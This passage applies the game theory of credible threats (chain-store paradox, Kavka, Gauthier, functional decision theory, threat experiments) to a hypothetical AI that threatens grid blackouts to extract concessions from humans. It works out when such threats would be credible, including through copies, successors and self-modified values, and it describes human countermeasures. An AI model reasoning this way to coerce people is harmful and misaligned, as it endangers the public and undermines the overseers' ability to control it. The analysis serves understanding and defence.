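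In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the competitors suspect that the chain may simply follow a rule of always fighting, whatever its payoffs. This suspicion limits how many of them would ever enter against a chain that fought every time, however many towns there are. Suppose staying out is worth at least three-quarters as much to every competitor as entering unopposed. If the competitors initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain follows the rule, at most four will enter. If they see a one-in-a-billion chance, at most 14 will.

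Milgrom and Roberts also show that the chain can profit from fighting even when a competitor knows it is ordinary. In their example, the first of two competitors knows this, and the second sometimes does too, but the chain can't tell when. Fighting the first competitor would cost the chain 0.2, and keeping the second one out is worth 1. A fight has an even chance of keeping the second one out, so the chain expects to gain 0.3 by fighting. The first competitor therefore stays out, although it knows the chain would prefer to share the market. Selten's induction requires the chain's preferences to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

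A more serious difficulty is that these results depend on which small doubt the theorist assumes. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever choice of doubt could produce almost any behaviour, and wrote that game theory does not help theorists make that choice. Their model shows that deterrence can be rational if people suspect the chain of liking a fight, but whether they do is an empirical question.

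The evidence is mixed. Milgrom and Roberts point to price wars in ocean shipping, and to those that broke out when Procter & Gamble introduced Folger's coffee in the eastern United States to compete with Maxwell House. They think the coffee wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City. But Wilson (1987), in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, reports that an experiment by Isaac and Smith found no predatory pricing in conditions where the theory suggested it should occur.

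Trockel wanted a solution that kept the competitors fully informed. He reversed the order of moves within each town, so that the chain secretly decides how it would respond before the competitor chooses. After seven price wars, the eighth competitor may then reasonably expect another. If nine competitors in a row stay out, the chain has earned 45. But trembling-hand perfection rules out this solution, because planning to fight in the last town is a best reply only if nobody ever enters there by mistake.

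### When both sides have a reputation to protect

Kreps and Wilson also consider a case in which the competitor, like the chain, has a reputation to protect. A single competitor can enter repeatedly, and it may be stubborn, meaning that it would rather enter than stay out even if the chain fights. An ordinary competitor then has a reason to imitate a stubborn one. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will soon give up.

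The side with the weaker reputation is more likely to give up at the start. Suppose the chain has a one-in-eight chance of being a fighter and the competitor has a one-in-ten chance of being stubborn. In a version of the model with continuous time and Selten's payoffs, the competitor would need a one-in-four chance of being stubborn to match the chain. It therefore has a 60% chance of giving up immediately. If it enters, the chance that it is stubborn rises to one in four, and the war begins.

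Kreps and Wilson found that competitors who each play only once have little reason to pretend to be stubborn, since others would get most of the benefit. If an AI makes demands on many separate towns, each town may concede because holding out would mainly help its neighbours. A national authority that decided for all the towns would have more reason to refuse, and the AI would have to take the authority's reputation into account.

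### When no encounter is known to be the last

Selten's induction starts from the last town. If there isn't one, fighting can be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium even when everyone knows that the chain is ordinary. Milgrom and Roberts describe the strategies:

- The chain fights every competitor who enters, unless it has ever accommodated one. From then on it always accommodates.
- Competitors stay out until the chain first accommodates someone. From then on they all enter.

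Let d be the probability, after each town, that there will be another. After an entry, fighting gives the chain 0 now and 5 in every later town, while accommodating gives it 2 now and 2 in every later town. Fighting is at least as good if

5d/(1 − d) ≥ 2/(1 − d),

which means that d is at least 0.4. We get the same condition if the game never ends but the chain values each town at a fraction d of the one before it. In Kreps and Wilson's model, too, if the chain discounts the future so heavily that d is below 0.4, an ordinary chain accommodates the first competitor who enters.

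Backward induction can still work when the players don't know exactly when the game will end. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, distinguishes a game that will end at some unknown time before a fixed date from one with a constant chance of ending. In the first, the longest time the game could still last shrinks to zero, so the induction works. In the second, the future looks the same however long the game has lasted. An AI whose operators will certainly replace it by the end of the year is in the first situation, even if nobody knows the exact day.

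Without a known end, the theory predicts very little. It is also subgame perfect for competitors to enter every time and for the chain always to accommodate. If the chain is patient enough, it defends all but every tenth town in some equilibria. The folk theorem generalises this to games in which the same players meet repeatedly. Rasmusen explains that if the players are patient and the game is unlikely to end soon, almost any pattern of behaviour can occur in some subgame perfect equilibrium. Reputation can therefore support a self-harming threat, but it doesn't have to. The models with a small doubt and a known end give much more definite predictions, which is one reason Milgrom and Roberts preferred them.

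### An AI that has to survive its own threat

A chain store survives a price war, but the grid AI might not survive a blackout, because the blackout would stop its own computers and the humans might dismantle it before they restored the power. A reputation helps the AI only if it can still make demands afterwards and there are still people who could meet them.

Suppose there is no known last victim, and that victims concede until the AI first backs down, after which they always refuse. Let G be the value of each concession to the AI, L its loss from carrying out the threat, d the probability that another victim follows, and s the probability that the AI survives and remains able to threaten. After a refusal, it carries out the threat if

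s × dG/(1 − d) ≥ L.

With the usual value of 3 for a concession, this gives the following limits.

| Threat | AI's loss | Chance that it survives | Lowest chance of another victim for which the threat works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short power cut in one town | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| Full blackout | 5 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Full blackout | 5 | 20% | About 89% |
| Blackout that destroys the AI | 5 | 0% | None |

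If s is zero, no number of future victims can justify the loss. Doubt about the AI's type does not change this, because an ordinary AI that caused a blackout to strengthen that doubt would not be there to benefit.

Small, repeatable harms are different. Suppose the AI can cut the power to one town at a time, which lowers its own payoff by 2 and the town's by 10. Conceding still lowers the town's payoff by 2, so a town refuses only if it thinks the chance of a cut is below one in five. In the model with a known end, the next town concedes if there is a large enough chance that the AI likes cutting the power, and each extra town divides the required chance by five instead of two. With nine towns left, a chance of about one in two million is enough. Selten's chain needed about 20 towns for a comparable effect, because its competitors risked less relative to what they gave up by staying out.

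Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. An AI that controls hundreds of local networks therefore has more reason to carry out a threat against one network than an AI that controls a single grid, because doing so makes its threats against the other networks more credible.

Humans can weaken such a reputation by lowering s. If an AI that attacked once would certainly lose its access to the grid, a first attack would win it no later concessions. This policy is usually believable, because people would want to disconnect an AI that had just cut their power even without the policy. But they need to be able to disconnect it, and they should spare an AI that backs down.

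The models may also leave out a great deal. Wilson wrote his paper for a workshop on preventing nuclear war, and he doubted that findings about firms carry over to political and military threats. Firms have met many competitors in similar markets, but there is no comparable record of AI systems carrying out threats, so it is hard to say what victims would infer the first time a system carried one out.

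### Copies and successors

For most threateners, it is clear whose reputation is at stake. It is less clear for an AI, because the victim of the next threat may face another copy of the same model or a newer version. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) separates the identity that carries a reputation from the individual who acts under it. For example, a firm can keep its name and reputation after its owners change.

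The conduct of one copy of an AI model should be good evidence about another copy's goals, since the two have the same weights. It is weaker evidence about the other copy's payoffs. A copy with generators may cause a blackout that an identical copy without them would avoid. The copies may also have received different instructions. Humans who learn that one copy has carried out a threat should therefore ask whether the next copy is in a similar position, as well as whether it is the same model.

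Copies also complicate the survival condition. If the AI cares only about its own future, it gains nothing from concessions that other copies win after its destruction. But suppose it values their gains half as much as its own, and its blackout would lead ten other copies to receive one concession each, worth 3. Those concessions are worth 15 to the AI, so it would accept its own loss of 5. A threat that destroys one copy can therefore be credible if other copies survive, the victims expect the copies to act alike, and the threatening copy cares what the others get.

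A successor is a harder case, because further training may have changed its goals. Suppose that after an attack, the humans think there is a 50% chance that the old model liked attacking. They would start with only a 1% chance for an unrelated model. If r is the probability that the successor has kept the old model's goals, the chance that it likes attacking is

0.5r + 0.01(1 − r).

For a single demand, the humans would concede if this exceeded 20%, which requires r to be above about 39%.

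Retraining can also make a discredited threatener credible again. Suppose the old model backed down, revealing that it didn't like attacking, and there is a 90% chance that its successor has the same goals. In the other 10% of cases, the successor is like an unrelated model, with a 1% chance that it likes attacking, so the overall chance is one in a thousand. That is enough to make the next town concede if the successor can threaten one town at a time with short power cuts and at least five towns are still to come.

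## Whether a rational agent must back down

Without a lock, later victims or doubts about its payoffs, the AI's threat is incredible. The argument for this verdict has three premises:

1. A rational agent judges each choice by what follows from that point on.
2. After a refusal, carrying out the threat gives the AI −5 and backing down gives it 0.
3. The humans know the AI's payoffs and know that it is rational in this sense.

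It follows that the AI would back down, so the humans refuse.

Several philosophers reject the first premise, because an agent that always chooses this way misses concessions that another kind of agent would get. The second premise is part of the example, and locks and reputations make a threat credible by making that premise false. Some game theorists question the third, because it requires players to keep believing in each other's rationality no matter what moves they see.

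### Intending what one would not want to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate. If it bluffs, its enemy will probably find out through leaks or spies. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that it would be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out.

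He also argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention just by deciding to. A rational intention has to rest on the agent's reasons for the act, and this agent knows that its reasons would favour holding back. It could only start a process, such as re-education, that might make it willing to retaliate. Strategists had already suggested handing retaliation over to vengeful people or automatic machines, and Kavka adds the option of handing it over to one's own future self.

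Kavka is mainly concerned with morality, but the grid AI has a similar problem with its own interests. If the humans can detect a bluff, the AI would gain by really intending to cut the power, but it knows it would have no reason to do so once they refused. It might change its values so that it preferred a blackout to a retreat. The second premise would then be false, and the threat would be credible in the ordinary way. It is harder to say whether an AI whose payoffs stay at −5 and 0 could rationally carry out the threat.

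Kavka's later toxin puzzle isolates this question. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. He is very good at detecting intentions, but he doesn't care whether you drink it. By morning you will either have the money or not, so drinking can only make you ill. Kavka concludes that drinking would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention and get the money.

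### Gauthier's change of mind

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, it is also rational to carry it out. Suppose the AI expects the humans to refuse by mistake 10% of the time and to concede otherwise. Sincerely adopting the threat gives it an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2, compared with 0 if it makes no threat. On Gauthier's 1984 view, an AI that had adopted the threat for this reason should cut the power if the humans refused.

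In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) rejects the first premise because he thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for the agent, including the options it opens up. A person who always deliberates by later consequences cannot sincerely promise to return a favour, and so doesn't get the favour. In the toxin puzzle, most people would agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into their mouths, if that would win them the million. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink the toxin, which brings the same money without being tied up all night.

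In the same paper, however, he withdraws his defence of deterrence. His new test compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. Suppose the AI gets its hardware by promising to return a substation afterwards, and returning it lowers the AI's payoff by 1. Keeping the promise leaves the AI with 2, and without the promise it would have had 0, so it should keep its word even though breaking it would leave it with 3. After a refused threat, cutting the power leaves the AI with −5, and it would have had 0 if it had never made the threat, so it should back down.

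Gauthier argues that a threatener learns something new when its threat fails. It made the threat because it expected to benefit, and it now knows that it hasn't. This doesn't fully answer his earlier view, because if an AI accepted a 10% risk of refusal and was then refused, its bad luck doesn't show that the risk was a bad one to take.

The test can also be too strict for promises. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer offers to help a neighbour in return for help with the harvest. There is a one-in-five chance that returning the help will leave the farmer worse off than if there had been no deal. Under the test, the farmer would break the promise in that case. The neighbour would therefore get 8 on average from helping but can get 9 by working alone, and so refuses. If the farmer could promise unconditionally, the neighbour would get 10, and the farmer would get 6.4 on average instead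 of 5.

Gauthier therefore lets an agent adopt a general policy and compare following it with having had no policy at all. By this test, carrying out some threats is rational again. Suppose the AI has a policy of threatening towns with short power cuts, and each cut it carries out lowers its own payoff by 2. It threatens five towns. Four concede, which gives it 12, and the fifth refuses. Cutting off the fifth leaves the AI with 10, which is still better than the 0 it would have had without the policy. On Gauthier's view, it can rationally carry out the threat even if there are no more towns to influence. A concern for reputation, by contrast, would give the AI no reason to punish the last town.

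He excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would be disastrous for the threatener to carry out. If a blackout would lower the AI's payoff by 100, the 12 it had gained elsewhere would not make up for it. A rational AI could not sincerely include such a threat in its policy, however unlikely a refusal was. The single grid threat also fails, because no other concessions offset the loss of 5.

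Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends a related idea called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and later follows it because it is the plan, even where it would choose differently if starting afresh. McClennen contrasts this with sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts which plans it would abandon and rules them out. Backward induction assumes that the AI is sophisticated, whereas a resolute AI that had settled on the threat would cut the power.

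### The act and the disposition

The standard reply to Gauthier is that he has shown only that a disposition can be useful. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, quotes an early version of Gauthier's 1984 paper, which describes "moving from the rationality of intention to the rationality of action". Lewis rejects this inference and its converse. He argues that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. If deterrence fails, however, having formed the intention may cause the agent to retaliate.

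Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sides with Gauthier and holds that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Gauthier objects that the standard reply makes rationality self-defeating, because a rational agent would have to get around its own rationality to get what it wants. But this doesn't make the reply inconsistent, as Gauthier concedes. People sometimes benefit from being unable to act in their own interest, like the buyer who bet that he would not pay more for a house.

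Lewis also considers how anyone could implant such an intention. An intention has to include something that motivates the agent to act, presumably a desire, which the act would then satisfy. He replies that if this desire clashed with everything else the agent wanted, the act would be rational only in a minimal sense. For the grid AI, we would have to decide whether the implanted desire counts towards its payoffs. If it does, E may no longer be below B. If it doesn't, the AI may cut the power even though E is below B.

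Lewis seems right that the usefulness of a disposition doesn't make −5 a good result. But he also accepts that an agent with the intention may act on it, so the humans could be right to call the AI irrational and still lose their electricity.

### Choosing a whole policy

Some AI researchers have proposed theories of rational choice that don't need a separate step of forming an intention. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) contrast their theory with causal decision theory, in which an agent compares what its possible acts would cause. An agent that follows functional decision theory instead asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer, including any effect on people who have predicted that answer.

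One of their examples is a traveller dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift in exchange for $1,000, which the traveller can pay only after reaching the city. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal decision theorist wouldn't pay once in the city, because they would gain nothing by it. The driver can tell this in advance and drives away. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver takes them to the city.

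Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leads to similar choices. Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that the agent considers complete policies, which specify an action for every observation it might make. It picks the best policy without first taking its actual observation into account, then does what that policy prescribes. They trace the idea of choosing whole policies back to Gauthier.

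The same reasoning can support a threat. Suppose the humans can predict what the AI would do after a refusal, and concede only if it would cut the power. A policy of cutting the power then gives the AI 3, while a policy of backing down gives it 0. An AI that chose by policy would still cut the power after a mistaken refusal, if such mistakes were rare enough. It would do this even for a single threat, which Gauthier's 1994 test rules out.

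This works only if the humans' decision really depends on the AI's policy. If they looked only at the payoffs and assumed that the AI would back down, they would refuse whatever its policy was. Cutting the power would then give it −5 instead of 0, so even a functional decision theorist would back down. Suppose instead that there is a probability k that the humans read the policy correctly and respond to it, and that otherwise they refuse. Planning to cut the power gives the AI

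3k − 5(1 − k) = 8k − 5,

so the policy is worthwhile only if k is above 62.5%.

An AI may find k hard to estimate. To follow the theory, it has to imagine that its own procedure gives an answer it does not give, and work out what else would change. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do this, which they call the theory's main drawback.

Defenders of causal decision theory also give a version of Lewis's reply, arguing that examples with predictors simply reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, whatever reasoning leads to it. This also describes the humans at the grid, who care only whether the lights will go out, but it doesn't settle whether we should call the AI's choice rational.

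### Victims can have policies too

Policy-level reasoning can help the victim just as much. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that would harm both her and her victim by $1 million if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000, and she cannot stop the program herself. She predicts the victim's response perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment.

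A causal decision theorist pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million once the program is running, so the blackmailer starts it. A functional decision theorist would refuse, and because the blackmailer predicts this, he never starts the program.

Always refusing also works against a blackmailer who makes mistakes, as long as they are rare enough. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a victim who always refuses loses $900 on average, while one who pays loses $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1%, paying is better. The smaller the demand is relative to the harm, the rarer the mistakes must be for refusing to be better. In a similar example by Soares and Fallenstein, the demand is $100 million and the harm is $150 million, so a victim could refuse even if the blackmailer wrongly expected payment almost two-thirds of the time.

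In the grid example, suppose the AI threatens only when it expects a concession and always carries out a refused threat. A policy of refusing then gives the humans an expected payoff of −10 times the probability that the AI misjudges them, while a policy of conceding gives them −2. Refusing is therefore better for them if that probability is below one in five.

An AI facing blackmail may have to consider copies of itself. In another example by Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer obtains an agent's original code and uses it to predict whether the agent will pay. The agent then gets a chance to modify itself so that it would refuse. A causal decision theorist would not modify itself, because its choice can't affect the copy the blackmailer is studying. An agent that recognised that the copy reasons as it does would make the change, and the blackmailer would predict this and not threaten it.

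If each side sticks to its policy whatever the other does, there is a blackout, just as when both bind themselves. Gauthier suggests that the rational response to a threatener may be "a policy of threat resistance", and that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people. Choosing by policy lets the AI make threats that it otherwise couldn't, but it doesn't give the humans a general reason to concede.

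### What players learn from a surprising move

The third premise requires the humans to be sure of the AI's rationality. In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) doubted that anyone relies on such an assumption when the stakes are high. In his first example, you can take a guaranteed sum or let a stranger decide whether you get a million dollars and they get one dollar, or you both get nothing. Most people he asked would accept a guaranteed sum of less than a million, although a stranger who wanted the dollar would give them the million. Rosenthal proposed that players should assign probabilities to each other's later moves, as they would to chance events, and then reason backwards.

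In a long game, even small doubts can change the result. Rosenthal illustrated this with what theorists now call the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. A player who continues loses 1 if the other stops next, but can gain if the other continues. If neither ever stops, both get 10. But the last player can get 11 by stopping, so by backward induction that player stops, as does the player before, and so on back to the first move. The first player therefore stops immediately, and both miss out on most of what they could have had.

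Rosenthal then supposed that players usually make the better choice, but less reliably when the difference in payoff is small. In his example, a player makes the better choice with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is that difference. At the last move, the player stops with probability 90%. This gives the player at the previous move some reason to continue, so the probability of stopping there is 78%, and one move earlier it is about 64%. Further back, continuing becomes the better choice, and it becomes certain before the start of the game is reached.

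A second difficulty is that players may learn from surprising moves. The second player in the centipede game gets to move only if the first has continued, which backward induction rules out. Rosenthal asked, about a similar game, whether the second player should ignore this evidence and assume that the first will be rational from now on. If not, it may be sensible for the second player to continue too. A rational first player who foresees this might continue on purpose.

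Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game where everyone sees all earlier moves, play follows the path of backward induction. Ken Binmore objected to this kind of reasoning because it depends on what players would do at positions that rational players never reach. Anyone who reached such a position would have evidence that rationality was not common knowledge. Philip Reny showed that in many games, the players cannot keep a common belief in rationality at every position. Aumann's theorem still holds, because it only covers games where rationality is common knowledge, but these points make it doubtful that rational players must always expect each other to follow backward induction after an unexpected move.

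The objection is weak against a two-move threat. The humans at the grid move first, so they have seen no irrational move by the AI. If they refuse, they do what backward induction predicts. The AI then moves last, so it needs no belief about the humans' rationality. Small doubts also cannot build up, because the game has only two moves.

The humans may still doubt that the AI will choose 0 over −5. By Rosenthal's formula, an AI with 5 at stake would be certain to back down, and the chance of a blackout would reach one in five only if the stake were 0.75 or less. These numbers are only illustrative, because they depend on how we scale the payoffs. Rosenthal notes that in a two-move game, doubt about the other player's choice is equivalent to doubt about their payoffs. It therefore doesn't matter to the humans' decision whether they fear that the AI prefers a blackout or that it will cause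 one for some other reason.

Adding a move can bring the objection back. Suppose a failed demand slightly lowers the AI's payoff, so an ordinary AI, which judges each choice by its later consequences, would make no demand. The humans think there is a 5% chance that the AI follows a policy of making threats and carrying them out, and that an ordinary AI would make the demand by mistake 10% of the time. A demand then raises their estimate of the chance that the AI follows this policy from 5% to about 34%, and they should concede. But if ordinary AIs foresaw this, they would make the demand too, and the humans would learn nothing from it. In a game as long as the chain store's, a threatener has many more opportunities to create such doubts.

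### An AI that acts on policies

Once developers can train or build an AI to act on policies, the humans have to find out how this AI chooses. The table below compares four ways of choosing in two cases. In the first, the AI made a single threat and expected a 10% chance of refusal. In the second, its policy covered five towns. Four conceded, and the last refused a demand backed by the threat of a short power cut.

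| How the AI chooses | After the single refusal | After the last town's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| By later consequences only | Backs down | Backs down |
| By Gauthier's 1984 view | Cuts the power | Cuts the power |
| By Gauthier's 1994 view | Backs down | Cuts the power |
| By functional decision theory | Cuts the power if the humans' choice depended enough on its policy | Cuts the power if the towns' choices depended enough on its policy |

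The AI's payoffs are the same in every row, so knowing them is no longer enough to predict what it will do. Suppose the humans think there is a 5% chance that the AI prefers a blackout, and a 20% chance that an AI without this preference would carry out the threat as a matter of policy. The total chance of a blackout after a refusal is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%, which is enough to make them concede. If they considered only the 5% chance, they would refuse.

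They can reduce that second risk with a visible refusal policy, which usually deters an AI that threatens only because it expects a concession. If such an AI still misjudges them 10% of the time, the chance of a blackout falls to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 6.9%. The policy then gives them an average payoff of −0.69, compared with −2 for conceding.

An AI may not follow any one of these procedures consistently. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) points out that a language model has to recognise the same decision problem in different wordings and ignore irrelevant details. The paper also reports that small models trained to notice when a problem lacked information they needed became worse at deciding when nothing was missing. Training an AI to handle one kind of decision well may therefore change how it handles others. Oesterheld and colleagues raise the related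 worry that a model whose instructions explain bargaining strategy may start to respond to threats more like a game theory text.

Reading the AI's reasoning could help the humans, but they would have to read enough of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action a model preferred as its reasoning progressed. The preferred action changed six times on average before the model settled on one, typically around the middle of its reasoning. Humans who read only the first few paragraphs could easily mistake a passing preference for the final decision.

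Developers may want an AI that keeps its promises even when it would gain by breaking them, since other people could then rely on it. They should check whether the same training also makes it carry out threats. An AI that followed Gauthier's 1994 test for single commitments would keep its promises but not carry out its threats. It would return the substation after a concession and leave the power on after a refusal. His extension of the test to general policies would weaken this protection, because past concessions could then justify carrying out a new threat.

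## How people and language models respond to incredible threats

Subgame perfection predicts that nobody carries out or gives in to an incredible threat. Economists can test both predictions by paying people according to how they play.

In experiments published in 2001, the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had pairs of strangers play a two-move game once. The first mover could yield or defy, and the second mover could accept or punish defiance. Nobody sent messages, so the threat consisted only of the option to punish. The game had two versions, which differed only in how much the second mover gave up by punishing. Payoffs are in cents.

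| Outcome | First mover | Second mover (punishing is expensive) | Second mover (punishing is cheap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover yields | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| First mover defies, second mover accepts | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| First mover defies, second mover punishes | 60 | 10 | 48 |

The threat is incredible in both versions if players care only about money, because punishing leaves the second mover with 10 or 48 cents instead of 50. But people treated the two versions very differently. When punishing cost 40 cents, 88% of first movers defied the threat, and no second mover punished them. When it cost 2 cents, the 25 pairs split almost evenly between yielding, unpunished defiance and punished defiance.

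First movers had the same payoffs in both versions and could expect to gain by defying if the chance of punishment was below two-thirds. In the cheap version, about half of the second movers who faced defiance punished it, so defying earned about 75 cents on average, compared with 70 for yielding. The people who yielded were slightly too cautious, but they couldn't have known how often others would punish.

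Experimenters control only the money, and players care about other things too. A second mover who punishes in the cheap version ends up with 48 cents against the other player's 60, instead of 50 against 90. Someone who is angry, or who hates being far behind, may well prefer that. Such a person's threat was credible all along, so these results don't refute subgame perfection. They do suggest that we shouldn't dismiss a threat just because the person making it would lose a little money by carrying it out.

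### Relying on other people's self-interest

People hesitate to rely on others' self-interest even when nobody has a reason to punish. In an experiment by Beard and Beil (1994), the first mover could take a safe $9.75 or leave the choice to a second mover. The second mover could choose $5 for himself and $10 for the first mover, or $4.75 for himself and $3 for the first mover. A first mover who trusted the second mover to prefer $5 to $4.75 would have passed up the safe amount, but about two-thirds of first movers took it.

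Goeree and Holt found the same caution in a similar game. In the version with the largest payoffs, the first mover could take a safe $4 or hope for $4.50. The second mover could reduce that $4.50 to $1, but only by accepting $3.48 instead of $3.50. In 80% of cases, the first mover took the safe amount.

That choice is sensible for anyone who thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the second mover will do something odd. The humans at the grid have a similar problem. Doubt about the other side's type would explain such caution, but so would doubt that people always notice or care about 2 cents.

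Some incredible threats work without anyone stating them. Goeree and Holt also had people bargain over $5. If the second player rejected the first player's proposal, only 50 cents remained, and the second player could propose how to divide it. By backward induction, the first player should demand about $4.50, since the second can't get more than 50 cents by refusing. The average demand was only $3.38, and second players often rejected the less generous offers. Those rejections cost them money, and most proposers seem to have expected them.

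Goeree and Holt thought that none of this would surprise Selten, who had long kept his theoretical work apart from his experiments.

### Threats and anger

Stating a threat shouldn't matter if words leave the payoffs unchanged. The draft paper *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) tested this with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. The first mover chose between splitting $20 in the second mover's favour and taking an extra $10 for herself. If she took it, the second mover could accept what was left or punish her by reducing both payoffs to zero.

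Each person played 20 rounds with randomly changing partners and at the end was paid for one round. In half of the sessions, the second mover could send the first mover a short message. Some rounds used a longer game, in which the first mover had to choose "take" twice and the message came between the two choices.

First movers shared 58% of the time when messages were possible and 41% of the time when they were not. The table gives the results for the shorter game.

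| What the second mover gives up by punishing | Shared, without messages | Shared, with messages | Punished if defied, without messages | Punished if defied, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 68% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| $2 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 50% |
| $3 | 35% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 20% |

Punishment becomes much rarer as it becomes more expensive, perhaps partly because the offence also becomes milder. Taking leaves the players with $19 and $1 in the first row and $15 and $5 in the last. Goeree and Holt's design avoided this problem, because accepting defiance always left the second mover with 50 cents.

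A little over half of the messages were threats, such as a warning that the sender would punish the other player for taking the money. In the shorter game, first movers shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. Second movers who had made a threat punished defiance 43% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had sent something else.

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this with a theory in which anger depends on expectations. A player is frustrated when the best payoff still available is lower than the payoff they had expected. The more frustrated they are, the more they want to reduce the other player's payoff. For the second mover, the value of an ending is

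own money − θ × frustration × other player's money,

where θ measures how strongly this person acts on frustration.

In the version where punishing costs $1, a second mover who expects the first mover to share expects to get $11. If the first mover takes the money instead, the second mover can get at most $1, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 1 − θ × 10 × 19 and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above 1/190. In the version where punishing costs $5, he punishes only if θ is above 1/30, which means his temper must be more than six times as strong.

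If the second mover had expected the first mover to take the money, he would not be frustrated and would accept. The game therefore has two equilibria when the second mover's θ is large enough. In one, he expects the first mover to share and would punish anything else, so the first mover shares. In the other, he expects the first mover to take the money and accepts it. A threat can move the players from the second equilibrium to the first, because a second mover who believes his threat has worked expects more and is angrier if he turns out to be wrong.

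This departs from the theory of Selten and his successors, in which the payoffs at an ending do not depend on what anyone expected. A modeller can still compare E with B at the moment of choice, but must know the threatener's earlier expectations to do so.

The participants' reported beliefs fit the theory reasonably well. Second movers expected more sharing after they had made a threat, and those who expected more sharing were more likely to punish. The link between expectations and punishment held even after the researchers controlled for whether the player had made a threat. This counts against the simpler explanation that people punish only because they don't want to go back on their word. Players who reported more anger also punished more often.

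The gap between 43% and 18% probably exaggerates the threats' effect, because people chose whether to make them. Those who made the most threats also described themselves as more willing to punish unfairness. The gap persisted when the researchers compared the same person's behaviour across rounds, but people may make threats in the rounds when they already intend to punish.

A comparison between sessions avoids this problem, since the second movers didn't choose whether they could send messages. Across both games, they punished defiance 30% of the time whether or not they could send messages. But first movers defied less often when messages were allowed, and those who still defied may have been the ones who had received no threat. The plans and beliefs of all the players are therefore more informative than these punishment rates. In the shorter game, allowing messages raised the second movers'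 planned probability of punishing from 38% to 45%, and the first movers' estimate of that probability from 41% to 60%.

So the messages changed the victims' beliefs much more than the threateners' intentions, and experience didn't correct this mismatch. Over the 20 rounds, sharing became more common and unpunished taking rarer, perhaps because people who give in never learn whether the threat would be carried out.

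### A person at the switch

These experiments allow a rough guess about what people would do in the grid AI's position. The AI would give up half a unit for each unit of harm. In the most expensive version of the shorter game, Dufwenberg and colleagues' second movers had to give up a third of a dollar for each dollar of harm, and 8% to 20% of those who were defied punished. In Goeree and Holt's expensive version, punishing cost more than the harm it did, and nobody punished. A person in the AI's position would therefore probably carry out the threat less than one time in five, the threshold above which the humans should concede. This is a large extrapolation from games played for a few dollars.

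An AI may have nothing like a temper, in which case humans who judge its threats by their experience of other people will overestimate the chance of a blackout. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes survey experiments which suggest that nuclear threats may also seem more credible when backed by automated systems, because such systems reduce human control.

The AI could make the opposite mistake about the humans. Many people turned down a poor offer in Goeree and Holt's bargaining game even though it lost them money. An AI that expects humans to concede whenever conceding would leave them better off may make a demand that they refuse out of anger.

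### Whether language models can work out the answer

An AI that can't do backward induction might carry out an incredible threat by mistake. Language models are trained on a lot of game theory, so a correct answer about a famous game may just be memorized.

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated memory from calculation in a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model did very well on textbook games with familiar names. They then gave it zero-sum games as tables of random numbers and asked for equilibrium strategies, counting a success if at least one of four attempts came close. It succeeded on 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

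Simply picking the action with the best worst case would have succeeded on 72% of the smallest games. Showing the model three solved examples made it perform worse, perhaps because it imitated them. But after training on small games with known solutions, it succeeded on 61% of the games with five actions, a size not included in its training. So even a model of that size can be trained to do better than the original did.

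The strongest models have no such difficulty. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that invents multi-stage card games with betting and hidden cards. Because the games are new, no model can have memorised their solutions. In one game, the players bet, may pay to peek at each other's cards, and then simultaneously choose Press, Hold or Bluff. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches in 50 such games.

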